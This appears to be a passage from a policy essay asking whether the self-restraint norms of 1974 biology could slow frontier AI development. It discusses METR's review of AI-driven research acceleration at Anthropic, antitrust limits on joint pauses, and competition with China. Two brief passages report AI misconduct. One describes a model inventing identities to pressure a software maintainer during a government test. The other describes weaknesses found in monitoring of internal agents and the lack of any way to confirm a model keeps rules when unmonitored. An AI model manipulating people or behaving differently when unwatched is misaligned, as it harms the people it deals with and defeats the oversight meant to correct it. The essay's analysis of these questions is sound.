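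To measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, they compared how fast the company's models had improved on AECI, the capability index that Kaplan used, before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

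METR needed access to produce even these wide ranges. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores from public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Scores from unreleased models made a lasting acceleration much more convincing.

Access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in its public August risk report that the acceleration was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, but the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

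METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that the outside review had some effect, though Anthropic may have been about to make that statement anyway.

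### What Anthropic could hide

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered, but it could not describe estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

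Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other developers. McCandlish conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. His argument for them is fair, since publishing how to do research faster would make the race worse. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement. One solution is to show the evidence in confidence to someone else who can check it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena it.

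METR has at least seen the material that is redacted, but it did not get to make every check it had planned. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. Outsiders would need checks of this kind to verify an agreement to slow down, and an evaluator that needs the company's permission can't insist on them. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might reduce its access to companies in future. Companies that run biosafety committees for clients have a similar problem, although METR was not working for a fee.

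People inside AI companies can also report what they see. California's law forbids frontier developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it covers only staff whose job is to deal with serious safety risks. Employees in other roles have less protection. Companies have also begun to publish incidents themselves. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that during a British government test, one of its models had invented identities to pressure a software maintainer.

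The condition of detection is therefore partly met. METR probably learned more at Anthropic in eleven weeks than anyone in 1974 knew about other laboratories' recombinant DNA work, but its access depended on that company's consent.

### Rivals at home and in China

Competition for customers, staff and investors gives AI companies at least as much reason to hurry as the credit for being first gives scientists. OpenAI's charter contains an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead objects that the charter has no measurable criteria for when the promise applies. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked it.

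The condition that coming first brings only modest rewards is not met. If AI systems soon help to build much better ones, a small lead could become permanent, and companies that believe this will treat the race as winner-takes-all. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it takes the danger of helping rivals seriously. The race may still be milder than it looks, because second place pays well. Several companies sell similar models to millions of people at once, and in the two-laboratory model described earlier, haste is worth little if the gap between first and second prize is small. Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

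Moving abroad is harder for a frontier developer than it was for John Zhang's fertility clinic, because the developer needs huge data centres and hundreds of specialists. American companies would find it difficult to escape an American norm by moving, but the norm would not cover Chinese developers. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, and David Sacks, a former Trump official, cited the danger of losing that lead as a reason not to slow down at all.

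If American developers lead by eight months and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead will last 16 months. But followers partly copy leaders, and if having less to copy slows the Chinese developers to three-quarters of their former speed, the lead will last 32 months. A moderate slowdown may therefore erode the lead more slowly than its critics expect, though nobody knows which figure is closer. The condition is partly met, since companies can't easily leave but an important group of developers remains outside.

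### When an agreement may be illegal

The scientists of 1974 could promise one another to stop because they weren't selling anything. AI companies, however, compete with one another, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as always illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

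Six days after the four company heads endorsed a slower pace, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued. They argue that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would give customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they cite the public replies to Amodei's essay and the employees' July statement. They do not object to any company slowing down by itself.

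A joint pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but Felstead explains that a court could easily see it as a restriction on output, a classic antitrust offence. Antitrust law normally triples damages. Congress has limited them to the actual loss for some joint research, but that protection expressly excludes agreements to restrict output.

Good motives may not be a defense under antitrust law either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive price bidding by engineers, which the society had defended as necessary for public safety. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent courts from weighing safety against a loss of competition.

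The companies can't count on the government to support an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

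Others think the companies exaggerate the danger. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for rules that kept out competitors. These views carry more weight because a business lobby assembled the panel, although the Chamber did not name the respondents.

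The two sides are partly talking about different agreements. Companies can probably share safety tests and incident reports without much legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public, and Felstead suspects that fear of antitrust law may have been why they stopped there. A joint limit on the speed of development, which pacing requires, carries much more legal risk.

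The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement in advance and say whether it would object, but its approval would not stop subscribers from suing. A narrow law would solve this. Felstead suggests allowing limits on output that respond to a specific danger, for a fixed time and subject to review. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but none appears to have become law. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were rewriting their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies could address safety agreements there.

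### Research done by AI systems

Every norm in the four biology cases applied to people, who could worry about their reputations or refuse to do an experiment. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without help, though researchers described "signs of life".

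Because an AI system has no career to lose, the penalties that make up L affect only the people who supervise it, and those people see less of the work than they used to. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and by the third quarter more than 45 times as much. At the later rate, an engineer who spent as much time on review as in 2024 could spend only about 2 percent as long on each line. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had already become the bottleneck.

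When fewer people are involved in research, fewer people also hear about an experiment and can object to it. Robert Pollack could object to Janet Mertz's experiment because she described it during a course. If an AI system plans and runs an experiment overnight, there may be nobody who hears about it in time to object.

On the other hand, a developer can record everything its systems do, which no university could do with its biologists. It can also try to train a norm into a model, so that every copy has something like M, the term for keeping a rule because one believes in it. Because copies of one model tend to behave alike, as laboratories do when they all follow a single lead, they would all comply if the training worked but might all break the norm if it failed.

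Both hopes depend on methods that are not yet reliable. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, they found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. No one can yet confirm that a model follows a norm when it is not being monitored. For now, a limit on AI research has to bind the company that supplies the computing and sets the task, because a promise by its researchers covers less of the work every month.

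### Scientific community or industry

AI research arguably resembles biology more than its setting in companies suggests. A few laboratories lead the field, and researchers founded or run several of them. Many of their staff know one another, and some have given up good jobs over safety. They asked the government for rules in July, as the biologists of 1974 asked NIH for a committee. The biologists had commercial motives too, since Stanford applied for its patent during the moratorium. Both groups also depend on specialised materials from a few suppliers, and chips are easier to count than plasmids.

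The opposing case is that corporate regulation is the relevant history. Academic biologists risked losing some scientific credit by waiting, while AI companies have investors, customers and contracts to consider. NIH never had much power over Genentech. The chemical industry's voluntary programme produced no visible improvement while it lacked sanctions, and the nuclear industry's did better with the backing of a federal regulator. One of the Chamber's experts argues that major AI developers have already proved they are not driven by safety, and therefore wants regulation before models reach the market. Even Lehane writes that democratic governments, not only companies, should make the critical decisions.

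The second case is stronger for any limit on the speed of development, where the commercial reward is greatest and antitrust law is most restrictive. The first has more force for norms that companies can keep without giving up much, such as sharing safety tests or reporting incidents. The conditions divide in a similar way. Those that AI meets at least partly mostly help people agree on a limit or notice a breach, while those it fails mostly concern what a company would gain or lose by breaking the limit.

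| Condition | Verdict | Main reason | Best counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small community | Partly met | A few companies lead, but followers are only months behind | The need for chips may keep numbers small |
| Early agreement | Not met | Companies have already committed vast sums | Fully automated AI research does not exist yet |
| Funders with conditions | Not met | Private money pays for the work | Chip suppliers could refuse to sell |
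| Journals | Not met | Companies publish their own results | Researchers still value their peers' respect |
| Threat of law | Met | State laws, a new Congress and EU fines | Some companies want a law |
| Local review | Partly met | Safety teams exist but answer to the company | OpenAI's tests did stop a release |
| Norm-setters | Partly met | Six companies have agreed to set standards together | Nobody can enforce the standards |
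| Detection | Partly met | Outsiders get in, but companies control access and evidence | METR saw more than biologists could in 1974 |
| Modest rewards for coming first | Not met | Companies compete for customers, staff and investors | Second place also pays well |
| No easy refuge abroad | Partly met | American companies can't easily move, but Chinese developers are outside the norm | Followers may slow down when leaders do |
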